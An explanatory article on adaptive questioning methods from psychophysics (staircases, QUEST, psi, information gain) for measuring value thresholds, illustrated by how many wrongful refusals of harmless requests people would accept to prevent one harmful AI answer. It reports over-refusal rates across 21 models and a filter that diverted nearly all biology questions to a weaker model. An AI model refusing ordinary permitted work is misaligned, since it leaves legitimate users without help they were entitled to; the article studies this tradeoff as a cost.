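# Adaptive questioning for finding human value thresholds

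## What is a value threshold, and how could one be measured?

A value threshold is the level of one value at which a person switches from refusing to accepting a loss in another. For example, a patient may welcome a more sensitive cancer test if it brings a few extra false alarms, but refuse it if it brings too many. The threshold is the number of false alarms at which the patient's choice changes. Economists call this an indifference point because a person at that level prefers neither option. Adaptive questioning methods find such points with few questions by choosing each question based on the previous answers. They come from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical quantities, such as the intensity of a sound, to what people perceive.

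Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) measured thresholds of this kind in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*. They asked 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to choose between a standard scan for bowel cancer and an "enhanced" one that would find one more cancer among every 5,000 people screened. The enhanced scan would also raise more false alarms, each sending a healthy person for an unnecessary colonoscopy, and the researchers varied the number of extra false alarms from question to question. The median professional accepted up to 1,250 for one extra cancer found, and the median patient up to 4,250. That was the highest number tested, and 38% of patients never switched to the standard scan, so the researchers could not locate many patients' thresholds.

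### The refusal example

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example with the same structure, in which an AI assistant receives harmless and harmful requests and cannot always tell them apart. More caution prevents some harmful answers but also leads the assistant to refuse some harmless requests. A respondent therefore answers the question, "Would you accept N wrongful refusals to prevent one harmful answer?" Someone who says yes when N is 32 and no when N is 128 has a threshold between those two numbers.

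N runs from 1 to 1,024 and is measured on the scale x = log₂ N, where each step up doubles the number of wrongful refusals. So x = 0 means one wrongful refusal, x = 5 means 32 and x = 10 means 1,024. Doubling suits quantities that people compare by ratio. Going from 2 refusals to 4 might well change someone's mind, but going from 502 to 504 hardly could. With doubling, eleven levels cover a thousandfold range.

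Developers face the same choice. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 different users who all send the same message, and picking the response that works best as a policy for the whole group. Anthropic considers some tasks dangerous enough to decline even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. If that one user in 1,000 would do harm, declining means 999 wrongful refusals for each harmful answer prevented, which is almost exactly the top of the scale above. One in a million is about 20 doublings, far beyond the scale. The threshold therefore depends on the kind of harm, so the question has to specify it.

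Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such decision. The company launched Fable 5 with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. It knew this would frustrate many legitimate users, but accepted that because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A later version of the filter cut diversions by about 85%.

Better filters can reduce both kinds of error at once. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models. The share of harmless prompts that a model refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and it had almost no correlation with the share of harmful prompts that the model answered unsafely (r = −0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors (0.80% and 0.16%), while Airavata-7B had high rates of both (40.70% and 11.70%). Much of the difference between models is therefore a difference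 in quality and tells us little about anyone's values. A threshold only helps a developer decide how strict to make a given filter. With a threshold of 64, the developer would keep tightening the filter as long as preventing one more harmful answer added fewer than 64 wrongful refusals.

### The response curve

People rarely switch cleanly at a single number. A respondent who accepts 64 wrongful refusals today may reject them tomorrow, and near the threshold such reversals are common. The response curve describes this by giving the probability of the answer "accept" at each level:

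P(accept at x) = 1 / (1 + exp((x − t)/s))

Here x is the number of wrongful refusals, measured in doublings, t is the threshold, and s is the spread, which measures how gradually the answers change around the threshold. When x equals t, the exponential equals 1, so the probability of acceptance is one half. Acceptance becomes less likely as x increases. The table gives the curve for two respondents who have the same threshold of 64 wrongful refusals (t = 6) but different spreads.

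| Wrongful refusals (x in doublings) | P(accept), s = 0.5 | P(accept), s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (2) | 100% | 94% |
| 16 (4) | 98% | 79% |
| 32 (5) | 88% | 66% |
| 64 (6) | 50% | 50% |
| 128 (7) | 12% | 34% |
| 256 (8) | 2% | 21% |
| 1,024 (10) | 0% | 6% |

Acceptance falls from 75% to 25% over a distance of about 2.2 times s. For the respondent with the small spread, this range runs from roughly 44 to 94 refusals. For the other, it runs from about 20 to 200, so a single answer at 128 gives little information about where that person's threshold lies.

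Psychophysicists call the curve the psychometric function. The logistic, the S-shaped formula used here, is one of several common choices. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, list the Weibull, the cumulative Gaussian and the Gumbel as others. They define the threshold as the point where the underlying curve reaches one half, and the curve's steepness as its slope at that point. A steeper slope corresponds to a smaller spread.

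Some answers have nothing to do with the question. A respondent looks away, misreads a number or clicks at random, and the result is a lapse. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* notes that observers in perception experiments make such errors even on easy trials, and that the errors squeeze the curve vertically. Suppose that a share λ of all answers are lapses, and that lapses fall on "accept" and "reject" equally often. Then

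P(accept at x) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp((x − t)/s))

With λ = 0.04, the curve levels off at 98% and 2%. The 50% point stays at t, but it would move if lapses favoured one answer, as they would for a respondent who clicks the left-hand button whenever they are distracted.

Lapses are rare, but they can badly distort an estimate. Wichmann and Hill give the example of an observer who has completed 299 trials of a visual task without an error at the strongest stimulus. On the 300th trial, also at the strongest stimulus, the observer blinks, has to guess and guesses wrong. A curve fitted with no allowance for lapses predicts almost no errors at that strength, so fitting this one error flattens the whole curve and lowers its slope from 1.045 to 0.560. When Wichmann and Hill allow a lapse rate of up to 0.06, the slope barely changes. In the refusal example, one careless "reject" at a single wrongful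 refusal could likewise make a decided respondent appear to waver.

### The parallel with perception

A hearing test has the same structure. The tester plays faint tones of varying intensity, the listener reports whether they heard each one, and the threshold is the intensity at which they hear the tone half the time. The same mathematics applies if we replace intensity with wrongful refusals and "I hear it" with "I accept", except that the curve falls instead of rising.

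Unlike a hearing test, a question about values has no known correct answer. Nobody knows the correct number of wrongful refusals, for example, whereas a hearing tester knows whether a tone sounded and can include silent trials to catch listeners who report tones regardless. *A Design Space of Vision Science Methods for Visualization Research* (Elliott, Nothelfer and colleagues, 2020) lists having a known correct response among the advantages of recognition tasks, in which viewers say whether they have seen an image before.

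The point of subjective equality, at which a person is equally likely to give either of two answers, is a closer perceptual analogue of the value threshold. In *Increased influence of prior choices on perceptual decisions in autism*, participants judged whether a circle, or their own direction of movement, lay to the left or the right of straight ahead. Straight ahead is an objective zero, so a participant whose answers balance at two degrees to the right has a bias of two degrees. If one respondent's answers balance at 16 refusals and another's at 256, they disagree, but there is no such zero for determining which of them is off, or by how much.

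This leaves three indirect tests of a measured value threshold: whether the person's answers are consistent with each other, whether the estimate predicts answers the researcher held back, and whether a second measurement on another day gives a similar result (test–retest reliability). *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026) relies on the first two. It compares two ways of eliciting people's preferences over what someone else receives, and puts more weight on the one that gave steadier results across tasks and better predicted answers to a held-back question.

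All three tests miss a respondent who accepts every level without thinking, because that person's answers are perfectly consistent, easy to predict and likely to be the same next month. Boone and colleagues saw something similar in their cancer questions, where 47 participants at first accepted even the largest number of false alarms. After seeing slides that stressed the harms, 16 of the 47 switched. Repeating the question would not have revealed any problem with their earlier answers. The study also included questions in which the enhanced scan found more cancers without adding false alarms, so choosing the standard scan was a sign of misunderstanding. A few value questions like these do have a wrong answer, but they are too far from the threshold to help locate it.

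### Measuring without adaptation

*Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) describes three classic procedures that go back to Gustav Fechner's work of 1860. Each has a rough counterpart in the study of values.

In the method of adjustment, the listener turns a dial until the tone is only just audible. The equivalent for a value threshold is to ask directly, "What is the largest number of wrongful refusals you would accept?" Health economists ask for a maximum willingness to pay in this way, as *When outcome is a balance* explains. This takes only one question per threshold, but respondents have to produce a number unaided, and their numbers can be very high. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* found, from a series of choices, that people would accept 205 extra false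 positives for one life saved, and cites an estimate of 47.8 for breast cancer. When an earlier survey asked women directly, 63% thought 500 or more was reasonable, and 37% would accept 10,000. The studies differ in disease and wording as well as in method, so the direct question may not explain the whole difference. Still, the gap between 47.8 and 500 is more than three doublings, a third of the scale in the refusal example.

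The method of constant stimuli presents a fixed set of intensities, typically five to nine, in random order. The equivalent for value thresholds is a fixed set of comparisons, such as the ten cancer questions that Boone and colleagues asked each participant. In a discrete choice experiment, researchers vary several features at once and estimate the weight of each from the pattern of choices. *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) used this design with two benefits of screening and three harms. Any fixed set wastes questions, because answers far from the threshold provide little information. For the respondent with t = 6 and s = 0.5, the answers at six of the eleven levels in the refusal example are each more than 99% certain in advance. The researcher cannot leave those levels out, because another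 respondent's threshold may lie among them.

A price list resembles the method of limits, in which the tester raises or lowers the intensity step by step until the listener's answer changes. The respondent sees a fixed table of choices and marks the row where their preference switches. For the refusal example, the table would have eleven rows, doubling from 1 to 1,024, and one mark would locate the threshold to within a factor of two. Agranov and colleagues use price lists to find the sum at which a participant is indifferent between keeping the money and letting another person have a lottery ticket or a delayed payment. The method is quick, but a single mark gives no information about the spread. The order of the rows may also matter, since Nichols and colleagues report that rising and falling sequences tend to give slightly different thresholds in hearing and vision.

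Health researchers sometimes change a question step by step until the respondent switches answers. *Different diseases, different needs*, a survey on gene therapy, did this with the treatment's risk. Adaptive procedures build on this idea, choosing the next question with either a fixed rule for moving up or down (a staircase) or a running calculation of where the threshold probably lies (a Bayesian procedure).

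Adaptive questioning is attractive because it could reduce the number of questions needed, and human answers take time and money to collect. Boone and colleagues interviewed most of their participants one at a time, after a presentation on screening, and offered each a £10 voucher. The ten cancer questions that followed yielded one threshold per person. A developer who wanted thresholds for many kinds of harm, from many kinds of people, would have to repeat this process many times. But even with fewer questions, respondents may tire, their answers near the threshold may be inconsistent, and whoever asks or answers the questions may manipulate the result.

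## How do adaptive procedures choose the next question?

Adaptive procedures differ most in how they handle a misleading answer. This example follows one respondent, with a threshold of 16 wrongful refusals (t = 4) and a spread of s = 1, through several procedures. When asked about 32 refusals, one doubling above the threshold, this person says "reject" 73% of the time. Suppose they happen to say "accept" on the first question.

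### Bisection

Bisection tests the middle of the range, discards the half that the answer seems to rule out, and repeats. On the doubling scale, the middle of 1 to 1,024 is 32. The respondent accepts 32, which leaves 32 to 1,024, so the next question tests 128. They reject 128 and then 64. Three questions have narrowed the range to between 32 and 64, as narrow as one row of the price list.

The respondent's threshold lies outside that range, so more questions will not find it. Bisection would next test 45, 38 and 35 refusals, get a rejection each time, and close in on a number just above 32. It cannot go below 32 because the move from 32 up to 128 covered two doublings, the moves back start at one doubling and halve each time, and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. A long string of rejections suggests that the first answer was misleading, but bisection does not use this evidence.

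### The simple staircase

The simple up-down staircase uses steps of a fixed size. In the refusal example, N doubles after each "accept" and halves after each "reject". A hearing test moves in the opposite direction, with the tone getting fainter after each "I hear it". Here is a typical path for the same respondent, again starting with the misleading "accept" at 32.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
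|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 32 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Accept (A) or reject (R) | A | R | R | R | A | A | R | A | R | R | A |

The misleading answer adds two questions, one to go up to 64 and one to come back. After that, the staircase hovers around 16. When N is above the threshold, the respondent mostly rejects, which lowers N. When N is below it, they mostly accept, which raises N. These effects balance at the threshold, where both answers are equally likely.

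The researcher estimates the threshold from the reversals, the levels at which the staircase changes direction. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, recommends continuing until there are at least six or eight reversals and then averaging them. The path above has six, at 64, 8, 32, 16, 32 and 8 refusals. Their average on the doubling scale is 4.33, or about 20 refusals. Levitt cites simulations in which this average was more efficient than a maximum-likelihood fit for experiments of fewer than 30 trials, provided the response curve is roughly symmetric.

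The step size matters more than the averaging. If the steps are much larger than the spread, the staircase jumps back and forth across the threshold and many questions are too far from it. If they are tiny, a staircase that starts in the wrong place takes many questions to reach the threshold. When nothing is known about the respondent, Levitt suggests starting with a large step and shrinking it. In one version, which Robbins and Monro proposed in 1951, the step on trial n is c/n, where c is a constant. These steps shrink more slowly than those of bisection, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, so the staircase can always get back to the threshold after moving the wrong way. A first step twice the best size reduces efficiency by about 25%, but one half the best size removes nearly all of it. A researcher in doubt should therefore start with steps of two doublings rather than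 half a doubling.

Staircases also need few assumptions. According to Levitt, the only essential one is that the response curve is monotonic, which here means that acceptance never becomes more likely as N rises. The curve doesn't have to fit a particular formula or stay fixed during the session. If the respondent's threshold drifts from 16 to 32 halfway through, the later questions move toward 32.

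### Levitt's transformed rules

A staircase can settle at a point other than 50% if it moves only after a particular sequence of answers. For example, suppose N goes up only after two acceptances in a row and goes down after any rejection. If p is the probability of "accept" at some level, the probability of two in a row is p². The staircase settles where an upward move is as likely as a downward one, so p² = 0.5 and p = 0.707. The table restates Levitt's main rules for the refusal example and gives the level at which each would settle for the respondent with a threshold of 16.

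| N goes up after | N goes down after | Acceptance rate where it settles | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accept | 1 reject | 50% | 16 |
| 2 accepts in a row | 1 reject | 70.7% | 9 |
| 3 accepts in a row | 1 reject | 79.4% | 6 |
| 4 accepts in a row | 1 reject | 84.1% | 5 |
| 1 accept | 2 rejects in a row | 29.3% | 29 |
| 1 accept | 4 rejects in a row | 15.9% | 51 |
| 2 accepts out of 3 | 2 rejects out of 3 | 50% | 16 |

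Hearing researchers often need the higher percentages because, in many of their tests, the listener says which of two intervals contained the tone, and a listener who hears nothing still scores 50% by guessing. Value questions involve no such guessing, so the researcher wants the 50% point, which only the rules in the top and bottom rows reach. A researcher who used the two-in-a-row rule popular in hearing research would report a threshold of 9 for someone whose threshold is 16, and the error would be larger for people with a larger spread.

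The two-out-of-three rule takes two or three questions per move, but it can help with careless respondents. Levitt and Rabiner used it in 1967 for a speech test in which listeners' scores levelled off at about 80%. If each answer is positive with probability p, at least two out of three are positive with probability p²(3 − 2p). This raises 80% to about 90%, so the staircase behaves more as if the listener were reliable.

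The other rules are useful in pairs. One staircase that settles at 70.7% and another that settles at 29.3% bracket the threshold, and the distance between them is 1.76 times s, which gives a measure of the spread. Levitt tried this with five listeners who judged whether a voice came from their left or right. Each measurement of the spread took about 60 trials. The four-in-a-row rules took 76, but their results were more precise even after accounting for the extra trials. Few people would answer that many versions of the refusal question to measure how much their answers vary.

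### PEST

PEST (Parameter Estimation by Sequential Testing), which Taylor and Creelman published in 1967, halves the step size when the staircase reverses and doubles it after several moves in the same direction. It stops when the step shrinks to a preset size. A PEST run that began at 1,024 refusals with steps of one doubling would soon move two and then four doublings at a time, and would take smaller steps once it had overshot 16. Because steps can grow again, PEST can also catch up with a threshold that moves during the session.

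PEST repeats the same level until the number of positive answers differs significantly from the number expected at the target point (King-Smith et al., 1994, *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method*). For value questions, this means asking several times in a row whether someone would accept 64 refusals. The respondent recognises the repeated number and may simply repeat their answer, whereas a listener cannot easily tell whether two faint tones were identical.

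### Updating with Bayes' rule

A staircase chooses its next move from the last answer or the last few, and ignores how surprising each one was. QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, uses every answer by keeping a probability for each possible threshold. It assumes that the response curve has a known shape and spread, that the threshold stays put during the session, and that the answers are independent of each other. After each answer, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

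P(t | answer) = P(answer | t) × P(t) / P(answer)

P(t), the prior, is the probability of threshold t before the answer. P(answer | t) is the chance that a person with threshold t would give this answer, and it comes from the response curve. P(answer) is the sum of P(answer | t) × P(t) over all thresholds, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the refusal example, each of the eleven thresholds from 0 to 10 doublings starts with a probability of 1/11, or 9.1%. The mean threshold is 5. The first question is about 32 refusals (x = 5), and the respondent accepts. With s = 1, a person with threshold t accepts with probability 1 / (1 + exp(5 − t)). These probabilities add up to 5.5 across the eleven thresholds, so dividing each by 5.5 gives the new probability of that threshold. The table shows seven of the eleven.

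| Possible threshold (t in doublings) | Chance of "accept" at 32 | Probability after "accept" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (0) | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 4 (2) | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 16 (4) | 26.9% | 4.9% |
| 32 (5) | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 64 (6) | 73.1% | 13.3% |
| 256 (8) | 95.3% | 17.3% |
| 1,024 (10) | 99.3% | 18.1% |

The answer raises the mean threshold from 5 to about 7.5, or from 32 refusals to about 175. Thresholds of 16 or less still have a combined probability of 8%, which later answers can raise. Bisection would have set that probability to zero, and no later answer could have raised it. Bisection is the special case of this calculation in which the spread is zero and every answer is certain to be correct.

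Watson and Pelli's version of QUEST asks the next question at the mode of the probability distribution over thresholds, which is the most probable threshold. This works badly if all thresholds start out equally probable, because after one "accept" the most probable threshold is the top of the range, and the next question would be about 1,024 refusals. Watson and Pelli started from a bell-shaped distribution, which reduces such jumps. King-Smith et al. compared the mean, median and mode by working through every possible series of answers in tests of up to 20 trials. The mean gave the most precise estimates, followed by the median and then the mode. King-Smith et al. called the version that uses the mean ZEST. Psychtoolbox's *Quest*, a set of functions for vision experiments, offers the mean, the mode and a quantile of the distribution. According to Psychtoolbox, Pelli recommended the mean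 in 1987.

Using the mean, rounded to the nearest doubling, the respondent's session continues like this:

| Question | Wrongful refusals | Answer | Mean threshold in doublings (refusals) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 5.0 (32) | 3.2 |
| 1 | 32 | accept | 7.5 (175) | 2.0 |
| 2 | 128 | reject | 5.9 (62) | 1.8 |
| 3 | 64 | reject | 4.9 (31) | 1.5 |
| 4 | 32 | reject | 4.2 (18) | 1.4 |

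The first three questions and answers match those in the bisection example. Bisection placed the threshold between 32 and 64, but here the two rejections pull the mean down to 31, and the fourth question returns to 32. The respondent rejects it, contradicting their first answer. The two answers at 32 largely cancel out, and the rejections at 64 and 128 push the estimate further down to 18. After four questions, at 32, 64, 32 and 16, the staircase was also in the right area, but it had not yet produced an estimate or a measure of uncertainty.

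### Expected information gain

Asking at the mean is a rule of thumb. A more general approach works out, before asking, how much each possible question would reduce the uncertainty on average. This quantity is the expected information gain. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024), in *Knowing what to know*, give a formula for it which, for a question at level x, becomes:

EIG(x) = Σ_y P(y) × Σ_t P(t | y) × log₂ [P(t | y) / P(t)]

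Here y is the answer, "accept" or "reject". For each possible answer, the procedure calculates the new probabilities with Bayes' rule and measures how far they differ from the current ones. It then averages the two results, weighting each by how likely that answer is. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

The same quantity has a second form that is easier to compute:

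EIG(x) = H(answer) − Σ_t P(t) × H(answer | t)

H(answer) is the entropy of the answer, which measures how unpredictable it is. If the probability of "accept" is p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is one bit at p = ½ and zero when the answer is certain. The term subtracted from H(answer) is the unpredictability that would remain even if the threshold were known. It comes from response noise and gives no information about the threshold.

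At the start of the refusal example, both answers to a question about 32 refusals are equally likely, so H(answer) is 1 bit. Response noise accounts for 0.42 bits, leaving an expected gain of 0.58 bits. The table gives the expected gain for several levels, before the first question and again after the respondent has accepted 32 refusals.

| Wrongful refusals | Expected gain before question 1 (bits) | Expected gain before question 2 (bits) |
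|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| 64 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 128 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 1,024 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The best second question is about 128 refusals, as it was using the mean. Expected information gain also gives 64 and 32 for the third and fourth questions, so both rules produce the same session. The exact choice matters little near the best level. In the table, a second question about 64 or 256 refusals would have yielded over 90% as much information as one about 128, while one about 1,024 would have yielded less than half as much.

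Subtracting the noise is essential. *MEDTEG (Minimum Entropy Dynamic Test Grids)* (Jones, 2025) illustrates why with tests of the visual field. If a patient's response curve is flat, so that they answer "yes" half the time whatever the brightness, each answer is as unpredictable as it can be, but none reveals what the patient can see. A procedure that chose questions only by how uncertain the answers were could get stuck testing such a region. The same would happen with someone who answered the refusal questions by tossing a coin.

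### When the spread is unknown too

The worked example assumed s = 1, but a researcher rarely knows a respondent's spread in advance. The psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler introduced in 1999, keeps a probability for every combination of threshold and spread. It then selects the question with the largest expected information gain about both. For example, suppose the spread is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, and every threshold is again equally likely. The respondent's four answers, which include a contradiction at 32, raise the probability of the larger spread from 50% to 65%.

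A question right at the threshold is best for locating the threshold but provides almost no information about the spread, because everyone accepts half the time there, whatever their spread. For a bell-shaped curve, Levitt calculates that the best questions for estimating the spread lie about 1.6 standard deviations from the midpoint. A compromise is to ask questions one standard deviation on either side, which gives roughly 70% of the maximum information about both the threshold and the spread. The psi method finds such compromises automatically. A simple staircase does not, and *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* warns that it may cover too narrow a range of probabilities to estimate more than one parameter.

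A developer who needs only the threshold does not want to use questions to measure the spread. Prins's psi-marginal method (2013) modifies the psi method for this purpose. It still allows for an unknown spread, but it chooses each question only for the information the answer is expected to give about the threshold. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated vision tests, psi-marginal reached about the same precision with 60 trials as the original psi method did with 120.

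*QUEST+* (Watson, 2017) extends this approach to any number of unknown parameters, any number of quantities that vary between questions, and more than two possible answers. A refusal questionnaire could include "I can't decide" as a third answer, with its own probability curve that peaks near the threshold. It could also estimate the lapse rate along with the threshold and the spread.

Adaptive design optimization is the most general of these methods. It applies the same calculation to any mathematical model that gives the probability of each answer, not just models with thresholds or S-shaped curves. Researchers have used it to measure how steeply people discount delayed rewards, as in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*. It can also choose questions that distinguish between rival models, such as one in which people weigh refusals against harms and one in which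 they follow a fixed limit. This second use is riskier. In simulations by Sloman and colleagues, adaptive questions found a parameter faster than a fixed set even when the prior did not match the population. But when the aim was to choose between models, a mismatched prior could favour the wrong model, and adaptive questioning made this bias worse.

### Where to start

A Bayesian procedure needs a prior, which sets the range of possible thresholds and the probability of each. If the range stops at 1,024, someone who would accept a million wrongful refusals gets an estimate of about 1,024, and the researcher can't tell from that number that it is too low. The range can extend beyond the levels that the researcher is willing to ask about. King-Smith et al. report contrast thresholds above 100%, which no screen can display, because QUEST inferred them from answers at lower contrasts. Extending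 the refusal range from 10 to 20 doublings adds only about one bit to the initial uncertainty, so the procedure has little more to resolve.

The range allowed for the spread should also be generous. Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye (2022), in *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations*, excluded three people from an experiment on judging disk size because their estimated spreads had reached the top of the range.

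Laboratories with plenty of past data can use it to estimate which thresholds are likely before questioning begins. King-Smith et al. fitted their prior to 18,944 earlier contrast thresholds. For value thresholds, this could pull the estimates for unusual people towards the average. If earlier respondents had thresholds of around 128, with a standard deviation of one doubling, and the researcher used a matching bell-shaped prior, the four answers in the example would have given an estimate of 59 refusals instead of 18. More questions would shrink the difference, but adaptive methods are meant to ask few. Sloman and colleagues cite simulations in which equal starting probabilities led to less bias than other common choices. When dissenters matter, equal probabilities over a wide range are the safer default.

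### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of questions, which also makes the length of the session predictable. Paire and colleagues ended their QUEST+ sessions after 64 trials. Staircases usually stop after a set number of reversals. In *Usual settings for the transformed up-down procedure*, Kaernbach suggests 12 or 16 reversals and averages all the levels after the fourth. He also stops shrinking the steps at that point because real people's response curves fluctuate, unlike those in simulations.

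Bayesian procedures can stop when the estimate is precise enough. King-Smith et al. suggest ending the test when the variance of the threshold distribution falls below a preset value. In the refusal example, the standard deviation was still 1.4 doublings after four answers, so the threshold could easily be 7 or 47. A researcher who wanted a standard deviation of half a doubling would need about 16 questions for someone with a spread of 1, even if every question fell exactly on the threshold.

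This rule depends on the assumed spread. If the procedure had assumed s = 0.5, the same four answers would have given a standard deviation of 0.8 and an estimate of 27 refusals. It would have stopped too early and reported more precision than the answers justified. Estimating the spread along with the threshold reduces this risk, but setting a fixed minimum number of questions is also sensible.

### Common safeguards

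A respondent who notices that each "accept" leads to a larger number can anticipate the next question and adjust their answers. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* points out that people may change their behaviour when they see an experiment adapting to them. The usual remedy is to run two or more staircases at once and switch between them at random. Paire and colleagues ran three, starting far above, far below and at the expected threshold. In a study of refusals, one staircase might use medical questions and another computer security questions, so that successive numbers follow no obvious pattern.

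Interleaving can also show whether one answer influences the next. Levitt describes two identical staircases, one used for the next question after every "yes" and the other after every "no". If the previous answer has no effect, both should settle at the same level. For one listener trying to detect a faint tone, the curves after a "yes" and after a "no" were about one decibel apart at the 50% point. The check would suit value questions, because someone who has just accepted a large number may want to appear consistent.

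To limit the damage from lapses, the researcher can build a lapse rate into the response curve. Suppose the respondent with a threshold of 16 accidentally clicks "accept" at 1,024. Without a lapse rate, the curve gives this answer a probability of 0.25%, and the click multiplies the odds that the threshold is 1,024 rather than 16 by about 200. With a lapse rate of 4%, the factor is only 22, so later answers can correct the error much sooner.

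Adaptive sessions are also tiring because they concentrate on the questions that the respondent finds hardest. Researchers who test children therefore mix in easier ones. In *Temporal representation impairment in developmental dyslexia for unisensory and multisensory stimuli*, about 20% of the trials were easy ones included to encourage the children. *Psychophysics with children* combined several safeguards: two interleaved QUEST sequences of 32 trials each, 16 catch trials, a lapse rate of 2%, and random shifts that kept the questions from clustering at the threshold. Bayesian procedures allow such additions because Bayes' rule applies to any question, however it was chosen. In the refusal example, an occasional question about 1 or 1,024 refusals would give most respondents a rest and expose some of those who were clicking at random.

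Such questions also protect against a more basic error, which is assuming that the response curve keeps falling. Someone might reject 256 wrongful refusals but accept 1,024, reasoning that so strict a filter must be guarding against something terrible. Chopin and colleagues simulated a similar problem in depth perception, where people fail to see depth when the difference between the two eyes' images is either too small or too large. Every method that assumed a steadily rising curve failed, with typical errors above 4,000%, even with 120 trials. Versions that allowed the curve to turn back had typical errors below 5%, but they were more likely to mistake random answers for a real threshold. With 60 trials, the flexible version of psi-marginal made this mistake for about 4% of simulated random responders, compared with almost none for the version that assumed a steadily rising curve. With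 120 trials, the flexible version's rate fell to about 0.15%.

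## How many questions can adaptive choice save in principle?

Adaptive procedures save questions by asking most of them near the threshold. The saving depends on how little information questions far from the threshold provide, and on how many of them a fixed list has to include. Both follow from the response curve, so a researcher can calculate the largest possible saving before questioning anyone.

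### The information in one answer

Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how precisely an answer can locate a threshold. On the logistic curve, a small shift in the threshold t changes the acceptance rate p at a given level by p(1 − p)/s times the shift. A yes-or-no answer also varies by chance, with a variance of p(1 − p). Squaring the rate of change and dividing by the variance gives the information:

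I = [p(1 − p)/s]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)/s²

The information from a question is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1/(4s²). For the respondent with a threshold of 16 and a spread of 1, a question about 16 refusals provides 0.25 units of information. A question about 64 provides 0.10 and one about 1,024 only 0.0025, so roughly 100 questions about 1,024 refusals would provide as much information as one about 16. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* applies the same formula to test items, which reveal most about a person's ability when that person has an even chance of getting them right.

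Bayesian procedures choose questions by their expected information gain, which averages over all the thresholds that are still possible. Fisher information applies to one true threshold, so it is the better tool for working out the best possible result.

The information from independent answers adds up. According to a general theorem, the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased estimate is at least 1 divided by the total information. A standard error of half a doubling means a variance of 0.25, which takes 4 units of information, or 16 questions at 0.25 each. In general, the number of ideal questions is

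n = 4s² / (standard error)²

Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many questions. If answers were error-free, each bisection question would halve the remaining range, so Stanford's course says the number of questions binary search needs grows only with the logarithm of the precision. This logarithmic growth holds while the remaining range is much wider than the spread, because most answers are then reliable. Once the range has shrunk to about the size of the spread, chance errors limit how quickly the estimate improves.

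### The largest saving for one person

Now suppose that the researcher spreads the questions evenly over a range of R doublings. Plotted against x, the information forms a hump centred on the threshold, and the area under it is 1/s. Spreading the questions over the range gives an average of 1/(sR) each. Perfectly placed questions give 1/(4s²), so the greatest possible saving is a factor of

[1/(4s²)] / [1/(sR)] = R/(4s)

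The refusal scale has a range of R = 10 doublings. With a spread of s = 1, evenly spaced questions provide 0.1 units of information each, so reaching a standard error of half a doubling takes 40 of them, compared with 16 ideal questions. A researcher using the eleven whole doublings would ask about each level four times, for a total of 44 questions. The table shows how many questions are needed for other spreads, with the same target standard error and a threshold in the middle of the range.

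| Spread (s) | Ideal questions | Evenly spread questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | 16 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 100 | 131 | 1.3 |

The top row is only a formal result, since nobody can estimate a threshold from one answer. For a person this consistent, a more sensible target would be an eighth of a doubling, which takes 16 ideal questions or 160 evenly spread ones. In the bottom row, the ratio is 1.3, although the simple formula R/(4s) gives 1, meaning no saving. The hump there is so wide that only 76% of its area lies within the scale, so evenly spread questions collect less information than the formula implies. For a threshold in the middle, the share inside is tanh(R/(4s)).

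Adaptive questioning thus saves the largest share of questions for people who answer consistently, but they need few questions anyway. Very inconsistent people need many questions with any method. The table indicates how much the savings depend on respondents' consistency, which has to be measured in real people.

The threshold's position matters too. If it lies at the very top of the scale, half the hump falls outside the scale, so the evenly spread list needs 80 questions for s = 1 instead of 40, while the ideal number is still 16.

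Adaptive choice also saves more questions when the fixed list has to cover a wider range, as it does when the researcher knows little about where the threshold lies. If earlier surveys had shown that nearly all thresholds lie between 8 and 128 refusals, a fixed list could cover just those four doublings. For s = 1 and a threshold of 32, it would need about 21 questions, compared with 16 ideal ones.

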